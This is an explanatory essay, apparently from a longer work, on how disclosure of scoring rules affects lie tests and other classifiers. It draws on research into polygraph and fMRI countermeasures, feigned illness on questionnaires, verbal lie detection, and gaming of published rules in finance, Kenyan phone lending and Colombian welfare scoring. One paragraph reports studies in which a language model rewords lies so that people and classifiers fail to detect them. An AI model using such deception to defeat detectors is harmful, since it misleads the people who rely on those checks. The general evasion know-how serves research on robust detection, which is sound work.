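George Maschke, who runs the website AntiPolygraph.org, objected that the people who received only information in Honts's research had at most 15 minutes of instruction. He argued that nobody with a career or a prison sentence at stake would stop there. Rovner's volunteers had slightly longer. Maschke also noted that the "hands-on training" lasted at most 30 minutes and consisted of graduate students reading from a script, followed by a little practice. If half of guilty people can pass after that little training, the ability to evade the test is not rare.

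### A week with the manual

Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, gave people much more time. They divided 40 students into two guilty and two innocent groups of ten, and gave one group of each kind *The Lie Behind the Lie Detector*, a manual that Maschke wrote with a co-author and gives away on his website. Guilty students stole an envelope of cinema vouchers. Students with the manual kept it for at least a week before taking a version of the test that the US government uses to screen for spies and saboteurs. Honts and Alloway found that the manual had no significant effect on the test's accuracy, and concluded that fears about guilty people using such information "seem unfounded".

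That conclusion is too strong for groups of ten. If the polygraph had caught 9 of the 10 guilty students without the manual and only 5 of the 10 with it, the p-value would be about 0.14 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The usual cutoff is 0.05. Even if the manual really cut the share of guilty people caught from 90% to 50%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about three times in ten. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 25 guilty people in each group.

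Comparing the students' scores makes better use of the data than counting passes and failures. But with ten people in each group, even that comparison reliably detects only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, and most effects in psychology are smaller than that.

Rovner's results have the same weakness. None of his 12 guilty readers passed, but if reading allowed one guilty person in five to pass, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the 12 would. The two experiments make it unlikely that reading enables most guilty people to pass, but it could still help a sizeable minority.

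A past president of the American Polygraph Association, posting as skip.webb (2007) on Maschke's own message board, said in *Latest Study Indicates "Lie Behind the Lie Detector" Hurts Innocent* that innocent students with the manual had failed more often than those without it. He suggested that the website was doing more harm than good. The sample is too small to support this either. About 35% of the 20 innocent students failed, which is seven people. If five of the seven had the manual, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.35.

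In skip.webb's thread, Maschke complained that cinema tickets were a weak incentive and that the students reported spending an average of only 1.6 hours on the manual, which they might have exaggerated. The examiner replied that nobody supervises real readers of the manual either. The test also classified only 72% of people correctly to begin with.

This reply is good when applied to ordinary suspects, who may skim a manual the night before the test, but much weaker for spies, whose employers can make them study. Both men also had a stake in the answer, because Maschke had written the manual and skip.webb had led the profession it attacks.

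### People who improvise

Many people try to beat the polygraph without any training. In a 2001 experiment by Honts and colleagues, 192 people, half of them guilty, took a comparison question test about the theft of an envelope containing one dollar. Afterwards, 90% of the guilty people and 46% of the innocent ones said they had tried at least one countermeasure.

These attempts did not significantly change the guilty people's scores, perhaps because of the tactics they chose. Most people who tried something controlled their breathing or used mental tricks, such as telling themselves that taking the money wasn't really stealing. Trying to feel less guilty does not strengthen the reaction to the comparison questions. Only a few people used physical methods like those the trained volunteers had learned.

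The innocent people who used countermeasures appeared deceptive on average, scoring −3.9, compared with +4.6 for innocent people who used none. Honts and colleagues warned innocent people that countermeasures are likely to backfire.

The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. These people chose for themselves whether to use countermeasures, so the most anxious may have been the most likely both to try them and to react to an accusation. The experimenters also asked about countermeasures during a debriefing in which they told people their results, and someone who had just failed may have been more willing to admit to trying countermeasures. Self-selection also affects Honts and Alloway's finding that students who reported using countermeasures looked less truthful.

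Innocent people seem to have become more willing to risk using countermeasures. An earlier study, *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988), combined four laboratory experiments with 65 people. About 60% of the guilty participants reported trying countermeasures, and none of the innocent ones did. Rovner had assumed that innocent people would not look for ways to beat the test. Publicity about false positives may have made them more willing, but differences between the experiments could also explain the apparent change.

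Countermeasures carry another danger for innocent people, because examiners tend to treat them as proof of guilt. In a 1999 case, an Ohio police examiner testified that people use countermeasures "for one reason", to cover deception. Honts and colleagues asked three instructors from the US Defense Department's polygraph school to judge from the charts who had used countermeasures. Their ratings did not correlate with what people reported doing. In 21 of the 44 cases where the instructors accused someone of using countermeasures, that person was innocent of the theft.

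### Brain scans

Some companies have sold lie detection based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. *Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people can beat fMRI in a concealed information test. Accuracy in individual participants was 100% without countermeasures and 33% after they were trained to use them.

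Participants received simple training in linking some of the false items to tiny, hidden movements of particular fingers and toes. This made those items more meaningful and reduced their contrast with the true one. But the movements leave traces in the part of the brain that controls movement, so an examiner who knew about the trick could look for those traces.

Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*, therefore tested countermeasures that involved no movement. They scanned 20 students who were hiding a secret number between 3 and 8. In the countermeasure condition, the students focused on superficial features of the secret number, such as its font, and recalled personal memories for the other numbers. In an earlier study of face recognition, similar mental tricks had reduced a brain-scan classifier's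 accuracy to chance.

Countermeasures lowered the accuracy index from 0.86 to 0.71 when Hsu and colleagues averaged activity over seven brain regions chosen in advance. If the scores follow bell curves, the separation fell by about half, from 1.5 standard deviations to 0.8, which is similar in proportion to the effect of practice in Rovner's experiment. A whole-brain analysis was less accurate to begin with, but countermeasures did not significantly reduce its accuracy. Hsu and colleagues suggest that it may be more robust, though with only 20 people, the study could have missed a real fall.

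The students learned the technique while lying in the scanner and practised it for 12 trials. The researchers analysed the scans later, so no student could see a verdict and adjust. This casts some doubt on the idea that reading is harmless and only practice with feedback helps. Hsu and colleagues told each student exactly what to think about when each number appeared, whereas a manual that describes many tactics leaves the reader to choose one. If short, specific instructions like these work, publishing them could do more damage than publishing a long general guide. However, the students all took the tests in the same order, with the countermeasures last, and none of them had anything serious to lose.

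### Trained spies

In 2003 the National Research Council concluded that some fairly easy countermeasures can help guilty people avoid detection. It judged that physical methods worked better than mental ones and that a combination was probably best. It was much less sure how far the laboratory results applied to real examinations, where it thought countermeasures could have either a larger or a smaller effect. The experiments used staged crimes, and most used research assistants instead of experienced interrogators. In a real examination, both sides try harder, and a skilled examiner may get a confession whatever the chart shows.

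It also pointed out that most of the evidence that countermeasures work came from Honts and his colleagues, and it called for other laboratories to repeat their studies. The brain-scan studies partly meet this request, but only for concealed information tests, not for the comparison question format that police and security agencies rely on. At the time, few researchers had checked whether countermeasures changed the body's reactions in the intended way, which makes it hard to say why a method works or what trace it might leave.

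Such a trace would help the detector's owner. Examiners often claim they can spot countermeasures. The Council found some evidence that motion sensors can detect particular kinds of muscle tensing, but no evidence that examiners can detect mental countermeasures and no research on whether training would help them do so.

The Council worried most about examinees with strong motives and extensive training. It knew of no research on them, although it allowed that classified work might exist. It expected foreign intelligence services to develop such training, and saw little reason to trust the polygraph against their agents. But it was also sceptical of the manuals' claim that a little practice would give readers an excellent chance of passing, and knew of no scientific evidence for it. The later studies did not settle the matter, since they all tested volunteers with little at stake.

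Catching people who use countermeasures would not necessarily catch spies. Some agencies told the Council that examinees they judge to be using countermeasures may face the same consequences as those who fail. Since spies are very rare among employees, nearly all of these examinees will be innocent of spying. Some will have used countermeasures because they feared a false accusation, and others will not have used them at all.

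### The prosecutions of polygraph coaches

Rovner doubted that guilty people would find anyone to train them, because an examiner who did so would violate professional ethics and might commit a crime. But two American cases show that some people did offer training. In 2013 a federal judge in Virginia sentenced Chad Dixon to eight months in prison after he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and obstructing an agency proceeding. Dixon had taught countermeasures to applicants for government jobs and to convicted sex offenders. In 2015 a federal judge in Oklahoma sentenced Doug Williams, a former police polygraph examiner, to two years for mail fraud and witness tampering.

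Williams had been selling a manual called *How to Sting the Polygraph* for many years, and the National Research Council cited it as an example of how easy such advice was to find. But the charges against him were for personally training people. Undercover agents told him they planned to lie in federal polygraph tests, and he coached them anyway.

The government therefore punished people for coaching someone who intended to lie, while the manuals stayed in circulation. This roughly matches the experiments, which suggest that coaching is a greater danger than reading, although prosecutors did not have to prove that the coaching worked. Criminal penalties may make it harder for an ordinary suspect to find a coach, but they do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from training its own agents abroad.

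## Which lie tests survive disclosure?

Coaching helps many guilty people pass a polygraph, but the effect of disclosure varies among other lie tests. Questionnaires that detect feigned mental illness still catch many coached people, though coaching helps some escape detection. The verifiability approach, an interview method, seems to work better when the interviewer explains it in advance. Criteria-based content analysis, which is used in expert evidence in criminal courts in several countries, did badly at detecting liars who knew what it measured.

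### Questionnaires for feigned illness

Some people fake or exaggerate an illness to get compensation, sick leave or a lighter sentence. Psychologists often check for this with the MMPI-2, a long true-or-false questionnaire about symptoms and personality. Some of its items form validity scales, which help show whether someone is exaggerating. The F scale counts answers that are rare among healthy people, and the Fp scale mostly counts answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients. Other scales use symptoms that people wrongly associate with mental illness, or compare how many obvious and subtle symptoms a person reports. All of these scales depend on people who are faking not knowing how real patients answer.

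Aparcero, Picard and colleagues combined 99 studies, covering 19,536 people, in a 2021 meta-analysis that Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises. In some studies, researchers coached feigners on the disorder they were faking. In others, they told feigners that the questionnaire had validity scales and suggested ways to avoid detection. Coaching on the disorder made no difference, but coaching on detection cut the F scale's effect size by about 40% and the Fp scale's by about 10%.

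The table gives the effect sizes. It also estimates the share of feigners that each scale would catch at a threshold that flags 5% of honest people, assuming scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Scale | Coached on detection? | Effect size (g) | Feigners caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | No | about 1.98 | 63% |
| F | Yes | 1.19 | 32% |
| Fp | No | about 1.43 | 42% |
| Fp | Yes | 1.29 | 36% |

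Coaching on detection therefore halves the share of feigners that the F scale catches, but reduces the share that the Fp scale catches by only about a seventh. Across all the scales, the effect sizes for coached feigners ranged from 0.89 to 1.95, or accuracy indexes of roughly 0.74 to 0.92. The largest effect sizes probably come from people coached only on the disorder, since the Fp scale was among the best against people coached on detection and its effect size for them was only 1.29.

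*Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (Rogers, Sewell and colleagues, 2003) points to a flaw in the F scale that may explain the difference. The scale's developers chose the items using only presumably healthy people, so many genuine patients score highly too. A quarter of patients endorse 15 or more of the 60 items. A feigner who tones down his answers can therefore end up with the F score of a real patient. To do the same on the Fp scale, he needs to know which symptoms real patients rarely report. He can't learn that from a warning about validity scales or from a list of depression symptoms, which doesn't cover what to leave out.

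This explanation is plausible, but the F scale also performed better before coaching, and after coaching the two scales perform about equally well. The meta-analysis also includes comparisons with healthy people, which make the scales look better than they are. Rogers and colleagues found that the F scale separated feigners from healthy people by 4.05 standard deviations, but from genuine patients by only 2.21. A court deciding whether a claimant is really ill needs the comparison with patients.

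Feigners who avoid detection may also weaken their own claims. In *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching*, Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022) asked 224 students to fake lasting anxiety and depression after a car accident, and compared them with 58 genuine patients on the SIMS, a questionnaire of 75 true-or-false items about unlikely symptoms. The SIMS was worst at detecting students who had learned how such tests work, although even their average score was above the recommended cutoffs.

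On a standard depression questionnaire, these coached students averaged 6.9 points, compared with 20.9 for the patients and 23.7 for uncoached students. Many of them had apparently avoided exaggerating by claiming to be barely depressed, which would be unlikely to win them compensation for depression. But they resembled the patients on a questionnaire about quality of life, so their claims might still have had some value.

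Some tests of feigned memory loss seem more vulnerable. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* reports that in earlier experiments, people faking memory loss were fairly easy to catch if they knew only the symptoms of brain injury, but those who also received a warning and some hints about the tests often succeeded.

### The verifiability approach

A liar who gives few details may sound evasive, but adding details gives an investigator more to check. The verifiability approach assumes that liars respond by offering details that nobody can check.

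A scorer counts a statement's details about what the person did and perceived, and where and when. A detail is checkable if it involves an identifiable person or witness, or if a camera, bank card or phone may have recorded it. For example, an investigator could check a student's claim that he ordered a sandwich at a cafeteria counter by finding the person who served him, but could not check his claim that he looked over the food.

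Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, tested what happens when people know about the method. In the experiment, 44 liars stole an exam and claimed to have been doing ordinary things on campus, while 43 honest people described ordinary things they had really done there. Before writing their statements, half the participants learned that the investigator would look at how checkable the statements were. This led honest people to give more checkable details but had no such effect on liars, which made the two groups easier to tell apart.

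In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data from the people who received the warning. Honest people gave 17.9 checkable details on average and liars gave 7.0, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations.

The verifiability approach had a larger effect when interviewers told people about the method in advance, at 0.80 according to *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022). Two meta-analyses that combined studies with and without this advance notice found smaller effects. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) found 0.42 for the number of checkable details and 0.49 for their share of all details. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found 0.49 for both.

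An effect of 0.80 is still too weak for judging individuals. It corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.71, whereas the median for polygraphs in laboratory studies of untrained people was 0.86. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold that flagged 10% of honest people would catch only about a third of liars. The second meta-analysis also found a smaller effect in studies that gave people an incentive to appear credible, and real suspects have much stronger incentives than volunteers do. The meta-analysis called for larger samples and independent replications.

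### Attempts to replicate it

All 13 published reports in a 2020 review had at least one of the method's three inventors as a co-author, so Verschuere and colleagues repeated the exam-theft experiment independently, with 72 people and an analysis registered in advance. Honest people gave 7.2 checkable details on average, and liars gave 3.8. The effect was 0.50, less than half the original. It may have been smaller partly because honest participants spent 15 minutes on campus instead of 30, so they had less to report.

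This replication supports the basic claim that liars give fewer checkable details. But Verschuere and colleagues warned every participant, so their experiment cannot show whether the warning helped.

*Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci, 2026) compared people who were warned with people who were not. The study asked 410 people in Italy to write to a doctor for a sick-leave certificate. Half had had COVID-19 and described their illness, while the other half had never had it and made up an illness.

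| Group | All details | Checkable details |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no warning | 19.0 | 4.7 |
| Honest, warned | 25.3 | 11.0 |
| Feigning, no warning | 9.1 | 2.4 |
| Feigning, warned | 14.9 | 2.3 |

Among both honest people and feigners, those who were warned gave about six more details than those who weren't. The increase was entirely in checkable details for honest people and entirely in uncheckable ones for feigners, as the theory predicts.

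The size of the effect is a reason for caution, however. The averages and spreads imply that the warning raised the separation from about 1.1 standard deviations to about 4.0, five times the effect that Vrij and colleagues reported for studies with a warning. Many participants were acquaintances of the experimenters, nobody had anything to gain by lying well, and nobody checked the details. Having COVID-19 also produces test results and quarantine dates, which most illnesses don't.

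Ribatti and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier studies of feigned illness, checkable details did not distinguish honest people from feigners. In one, by Boskovic and colleagues, feigners responded to the warning by inventing checkable details, and they wrote longer statements than honest people did.

### A verbal test that coaching defeats

Criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) grew out of attempts to assess children's testimony in sexual abuse cases, where there is often no other evidence. An expert looks for 19 features that should be more common in true statements. Thirteen are supposedly hard to invent, such as unexpected complications and events told out of order. Liars avoid the other six, such as correcting oneself without prompting, because they think these features sound suspicious. According to Vrij and colleagues, honest people's total scores are higher than liars' on average,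 by 0.55 standard deviations in adults and 0.78 in children.

Vrij and two colleagues tested coached liars in *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (2000). They divided 45 people into three groups. One group watched a video of an event and described it truthfully. The other two received only an outline of the event and pretended to have seen the video. One of these two groups learned about CBCA beforehand.

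In an experiment with 45 participants, liars who had read about Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) scored significantly higher on it than other liars and about the same as honest people. A British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars' statements truthful. The sample is too small to show that informed liars match honest people exactly, but the experiment did find that reading about the test clearly helped liars. A later experiment with children and undergraduates also found that liars scored higher the more coaching they received.

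CBCA has no obvious defence against liars who know its criteria. A liar who thinks correcting himself sounds suspicious will stop avoiding it once he learns that experts count corrections as signs of honesty. Inventing complications takes more imagination, but the score doesn't depend on whether they happened.

### What a lie costs

The verifiability approach relies on information that honest people can provide more easily than liars. An honest person can name a witness with almost no effort or risk, but a liar who names one risks exposure if the investigator calls the witness. This difference makes a signal reliable in Spence's model, and it remains when everybody knows the rule.

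The risk a liar takes by inventing details depends on how likely the investigator is to check them. In the COVID-19 experiment, a feigner would have needed about nine more checkable details to match a warned honest person. Suppose that an investigator checks each detail with probability p, and that a check always exposes a false one. The chance that nine false details all go undetected is (1 − p)⁹, which is 39% if the investigator checks one detail in ten and 91% if she checks one in a hundred. At the lower rate, the main effect of publishing a rule that rewards checkable details is that liars learn to invent some.

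Only 46% of the people in Verschuere and colleagues' replication thought the interviewer was likely to check. Among them, the effect was 0.64 instead of 0.50. This fits the explanation, but the subgroup had just 33 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

The MMPI-2 is less protected, because a feigner needs only knowledge to beat it. Somebody who works out which symptoms real patients rarely report can easily tell other feigners, whereas each new false alibi needs its own evidence. The coaching in the meta-analysis covered the existence of the scales and general strategies for avoiding them. Giving feigners a list of the Fp items would probably make them much harder to detect.

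A rival view is that checkability adds nothing. In both the original exam-theft experiment and the replication, counting all details separated liars from honest people better than counting checkable ones (effect sizes of 1.56 against 1.14, and 0.80 against 0.50). Verschuere and colleagues suggest using the simpler measure unless somebody shows that checkability improves on it. *Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection* objects that a large effect size doesn't justify choosing a measure unless the measure also has a sound theory and works in practice.

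Disclosure gives another reason to prefer checkable details. Uncheckable details are easy to invent, and AI makes them easier, but a language model cannot make an invented witness confirm a story. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) found that a language model could reword lies so that people and software did no better than chance at detecting them, if it tailored the rewording to the judge. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model was much better than people at getting lies past a classifier when both could see its verdicts.

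However, truthful people don't always have evidence. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who was on a bus at the time of a burglary with one who was alone in her kitchen. The second may be innocent and still have nothing to offer, no matter how clearly the interviewer explains the method. Publishing the rule would help the first suspect but might make the second look worse by comparison.

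Another interview method, the strategic use of evidence, keeps the evidence secret instead of the method. An interviewer with camera footage of a suspect at a station, for example, starts with general questions and reveals what she knows in stages. Liars tend to avoid or deny facts she can prove. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies that found an effect size of 1.06. A suspect who has read about the technique still doesn't know what evidence she has, so publishing the technique should do limited damage, though he may learn to say as little as possible.

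### Lies inside true stories

Liars often tell a mostly true story and change only the part that matters, which psychologists call an embedded lie. These lies are a hard case for the idea that a test survives disclosure because beating it takes effort, since the true parts give the liar checkable details without extra effort.

*Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations* (Vernham, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) tested the approach with pairs of friends. In 30 honest pairs, both friends walked around a park together and answered questions about what was there. In 29 lying pairs, one friend walked around the park and answered the questions alone while the other stole £20 from an office. Both then claimed they had been in the park together. The friend who had gone there could describe the park accurately and name people who had seen him.

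Details that could prove the friends were together, such as meeting a tutor who knew them both, made up 32% of the details in honest pairs' statements and 15% in lying pairs'. Other checkable details, which did not place both friends in the park, made up about the same share in both groups. The method can therefore catch an embedded lie if the investigator counts only details that bear on the disputed part of the story.

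The investigator also has to decide whose word counts as evidence. Vernham and colleagues cite surveys in which 61% of people believed they could find someone to give them a false alibi, and 68% said they would lie for their oldest or best friend. So for many suspects, a false witness is not hard to find. The experiment therefore required something beyond the friends' own word, such as a third person or a camera. But participants were not told what the investigator was looking for, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on liars who knew.

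Another possible approach is to look for the part of a story that has less detail than the rest. *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements*, a thesis from Maastricht University, found that liars try to keep the true and false parts equally detailed. It suggests that some verbal cues may remain useful despite this strategy.

The explanation that liars give fewer details because inventing them is difficult and risky works least well when the only lie is about a motive. A man who visited a building to plan a burglary can truthfully report when he arrived, whom he met and what he paid for parking. In one experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, people lied only about why they had carried out a task, and an interviewer asked them only what they had done. They still gave fewer details than honest people, although they had no need to invent anything. Vrij and colleagues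 conclude that liars sometimes withhold details they could give because they prefer to keep their stories simple. A liar who reads this research can decide to say more, with little risk if only his motive is false.

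## What happens when people learn the rule that scores them?

Most people in the lie-test experiments were volunteers with little to lose. Companies, borrowers and politicians have stronger reasons to study the rules used to score them. In three cases, researchers know roughly when the people being scored learned the rule, or how much of it they learned. Two finance researchers published a list of words that investors' software now counts in company reports. An experiment in Kenya paid people according to how they used their phones and told some of them the formula. Colombia's government gave local officials the formula for deciding which families were poor enough for subsidised health insurance.

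Each of these rules estimates something, such as a company's prospects or a family's poverty, from evidence that people can change, and those people may prefer a wrong estimate. A deception detector has the same weakness, although these rules were not built to catch liars and some of the people who adapted to them were not deceiving anybody.

### A word list for company reports

American public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Many investors use software that counts the negative words in these reports to judge how well a company is doing. For years, the usual word list came from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald found that almost three quarters of Harvard's negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance, and they published a list made for financial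 documents. Their list became the leading one for such software. Because the list is exact, a company can easily search a draft for the listed words and replace them.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, tested whether companies did this. They used the SEC's download records to estimate how many machine readers each company had, counting an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and the heaviest downloaders included well-known hedge funds that trade by computer.

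If companies were adapting to the new list, those with many machine readers should have changed their writing more than those with few, and only after 2011. They should also have avoided the words on the new list but not those on the Harvard list, which had been available since 1996. The Harvard list serves as a control, because better business conditions generally or a fashion for cheerful prose should have reduced negative words from both lists.

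The results fit this prediction. Until 2011, use of the listed words followed the same trend in the third of reports with the most machine readers and the third with the fewest, but then the two groups diverged. Each standard deviation of machine downloads above the average went with a further drop of about one listed word per 1,000 in a company's reports, or 5 to 6% of the average report's roughly 16 per 1,000. The same companies did not use fewer words from the Harvard list. In some estimates they used slightly more, which suggests that writers were swapping listed words for unlisted synonyms.

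Among the words that only the new list treats as negative, those that companies cut most included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged", which fell in frequency by 10 to 35%. Cao and colleagues got similar results when they accounted for restatements of accounts, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, which suggests that the fall wasn't only due to companies having less bad news to report as the financial crisis receded.

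Companies about to raise a lot of money from lenders or shareholders adapted most, as they gain most from a favourable score. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits adapted less, presumably because investors could sue them for describing their business too positively.

Most of this adaptation looks like a change in presentation. If a company writes that its sales "were lower" instead of "declined", a human reader gets the same fact, but the software counts one fewer negative word. Such wording is evasive if the company is trying to make a bad year look better than it was, but word counts cannot show what managers intended. Companies with many machine readers also formatted their reports so that software could extract tables and numbers more easily, which helps anyone who wants accurate information.

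The study does not measure how many struggling companies the software stopped detecting. It reports that the listed words predicted share returns less well after 2011, as they would if companies were manipulating the count. This decline is poor evidence of evasion, since many predictors of share returns weaken after publication, partly because investors trade on them until the profit disappears.

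### Payment by phone behaviour in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that assess them by how they use their phones. Applicants can learn to game these apps. One fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates these lending apps and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it.

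Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app guessed about them. In one weekly challenge, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed from their calls and texts that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded behavior such as using a phone the way an intelligent person would. The researchers already had each person's true characteristics from a survey and a reasoning test, so they could compare what the app paid people with what it should have paid them.

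People were randomly assigned different levels of access to the rule. Some learned only which characteristic the app was looking for and how much they could earn. Others saw the exact formula in plain words, such as a base payment of 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. They could also use a free calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for any number of calls and texts.

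Before testing full formulas, the researchers measured how easily people could change each habit. They offered randomly chosen amounts for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, and recorded how much it changed. In their model, changing a habit by Δ units costs a person (c/2)Δ², where c is higher for habits that are harder to change. Someone who earns β for each unit keeps going until one more unit would cost more than it pays, which gives

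Δ = β/c.

In US cents, c was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. The ordinary formula for income deducted 0.4 cents per text sent and added 0.6 cents per call made. The model therefore predicts that the average person who knows the formula will send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one more call.

The researchers fitted the ordinary formula to the behaviour of people who had no reason to change it. They chose the robust formula's weights to minimize the error after everyone had responded as the model predicts. This applies strategic classification to real people. For income, the robust formula cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.40 to 0.11 cents and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to change. It reduced the weight on calls only slightly.

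The table shows the typical error in payments across eight characteristics (the root mean squared error).

| | Ordinary formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%. Switching from the hidden ordinary formula to a disclosed robust one would raise the error by only 9%. Disclosing the robust formula raised its own error by 11%. The standard errors on the 23% and 9% are about 6 and 4 percentage points, so the exact sizes are uncertain. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, a 2023 draft by the same researchers, put these two increases at 17% and less than 8%. The robust formula's advantage under disclosure was statistically significant for the eight characteristics together, but not for income alone.

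People who did not know the formula were bad at guessing it. Only 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75% for people who could see it. People who tried to look rich without seeing the formula seem to have sent more texts, for which it deducted money. Knowing what the formula was meant to detect was much less useful than knowing the formula itself, even though it had at most three inputs.

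The participants actually changed how they used their phones, and the app accurately recorded what they did. But making more calls does not raise anyone's income, so the changes made the app's guesses worse. A borrower who did the same to get a loan he could not repay would be deceiving the lender, whereas the researchers had invited the participants to try.

The formulas were weak even when nobody was gaming them, with phone behaviour explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. A lender with a more accurate rule would have more to lose from gaming. The stakes were fairly realistic, though, since the average payment was about $4 a week and a typical digital loan in Kenya was about $5.

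### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed families about their housing, utilities, education and income. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The national government designed the questionnaire and supplied the software, but local officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people.

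At first, many Colombians thought that having an interview was enough to qualify. Local politicians took advantage of this by holding more interviews just before mayoral elections, most noticeably in 1997. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people had recorded scores just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it, and this gap grew until 2003.

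Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores. So whoever lowered the scores had mostly entered false answers that produced a qualifying score, and had rarely overwritten the final number.

The clearest evidence comes from families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. About 415,000 people belonged to such families, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but all scored 31 and had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person had handled every interview.

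This was deception, and the people running the test were responsible for much of it. Some families may also have lied to interviewers or hidden their belongings, but that cannot explain thousands of identical answers from different neighbourhoods.

Politicians had a motive to cheat, because people who received insurance might vote for the mayor's party. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. The drop was somewhat smaller in places with more newspaper readers and community organisations, which make cheating riskier, though this evidence is weaker.

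Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people, in a country of 40 million, had their scores changed. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and it cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. The calculation is rough, and some of those people may have been poor in ways the formula missed.

Every municipality got the formula at about the same time, so Camacho and Conover could not compare municipalities that had it with ones that didn't. They instead applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to fake a low score. None of the surveys showed a drop at 47. A recession in 1999 made many families poorer, but this should have lowered scores in general and would not have created a sudden drop at the cutoff.

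The effect of releasing the formula is harder to separate from the effect of what voters were learning at the time. As people realised they needed a low score and not just an interview, politicians had more to gain by faking scores. Officials could learn from the formula how to fake them, but the growing demand for low scores probably explains part of the increase.

### How quickly people adapt, and who does it

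The Kenyan participants changed their behaviour within a six-day challenge, and Colombia's scores changed within about a year. Companies may have taken longer, because a draft of Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, two years before the reports diverged. Other researchers had cited the paper only 10 times before 2011, but 243 times by 2013.

The Kenyans could see the formula on their screens and were due to be paid for using it that week. Company managers first had to find out that a list in an academic paper affected how investors judged them. If a detector's owner sees no gaming in the first year after publication, that doesn't show publication was harmless, since deceivers may not yet know that the published rule is the one in use.

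Companies seem to have adapted faster to a more complicated tool. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that analyses whole sentences instead of counting words. By 2019, companies whose investors had more AI expertise had reduced the share of their sentences that BERT rated as negative, compared with other companies. Although BERT has no list of words to avoid, anyone can download it and test a draft on it. Cao and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that some investor relations departments do test drafts on software. The study of BERT covers only one year after its release, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

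In all three cases, some people adapted much more than others. Kenyan participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. Technical skill explained little of this difference, since people who rated their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%. The researchers could not observe the cause of most of the variation, so they could not correct for it person by person. Uneven gaming of this kind does lasting damage in Frankel and Kartik's model.

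Colombia's disclosure was the narrowest of the three, but it led to the most harmful manipulation. The administrators who received the formula were close to the data and worked for politicians who gained from low scores. Restricting a formula to insiders protects it only if those insiders want accurate scores.

### Designing a rule for publication

The Kenyan experiment shows that an owner can design a rule to lose less accuracy when people learn it, if she knows roughly how hard each kind of evasion is. The researchers measured that difficulty by paying people to change their habits. Their method would be hard to use for a fraud detector, because the most skilled fraudsters are unlikely to volunteer for an experiment that measures how they cheat.

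Rough guesses may still help. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different phone habits. The guesses correlated only loosely (0.30) with the measured difficulty of changing each habit. In simulations of the income challenge, a formula based on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with the measurements, but for intelligence it made almost no difference.

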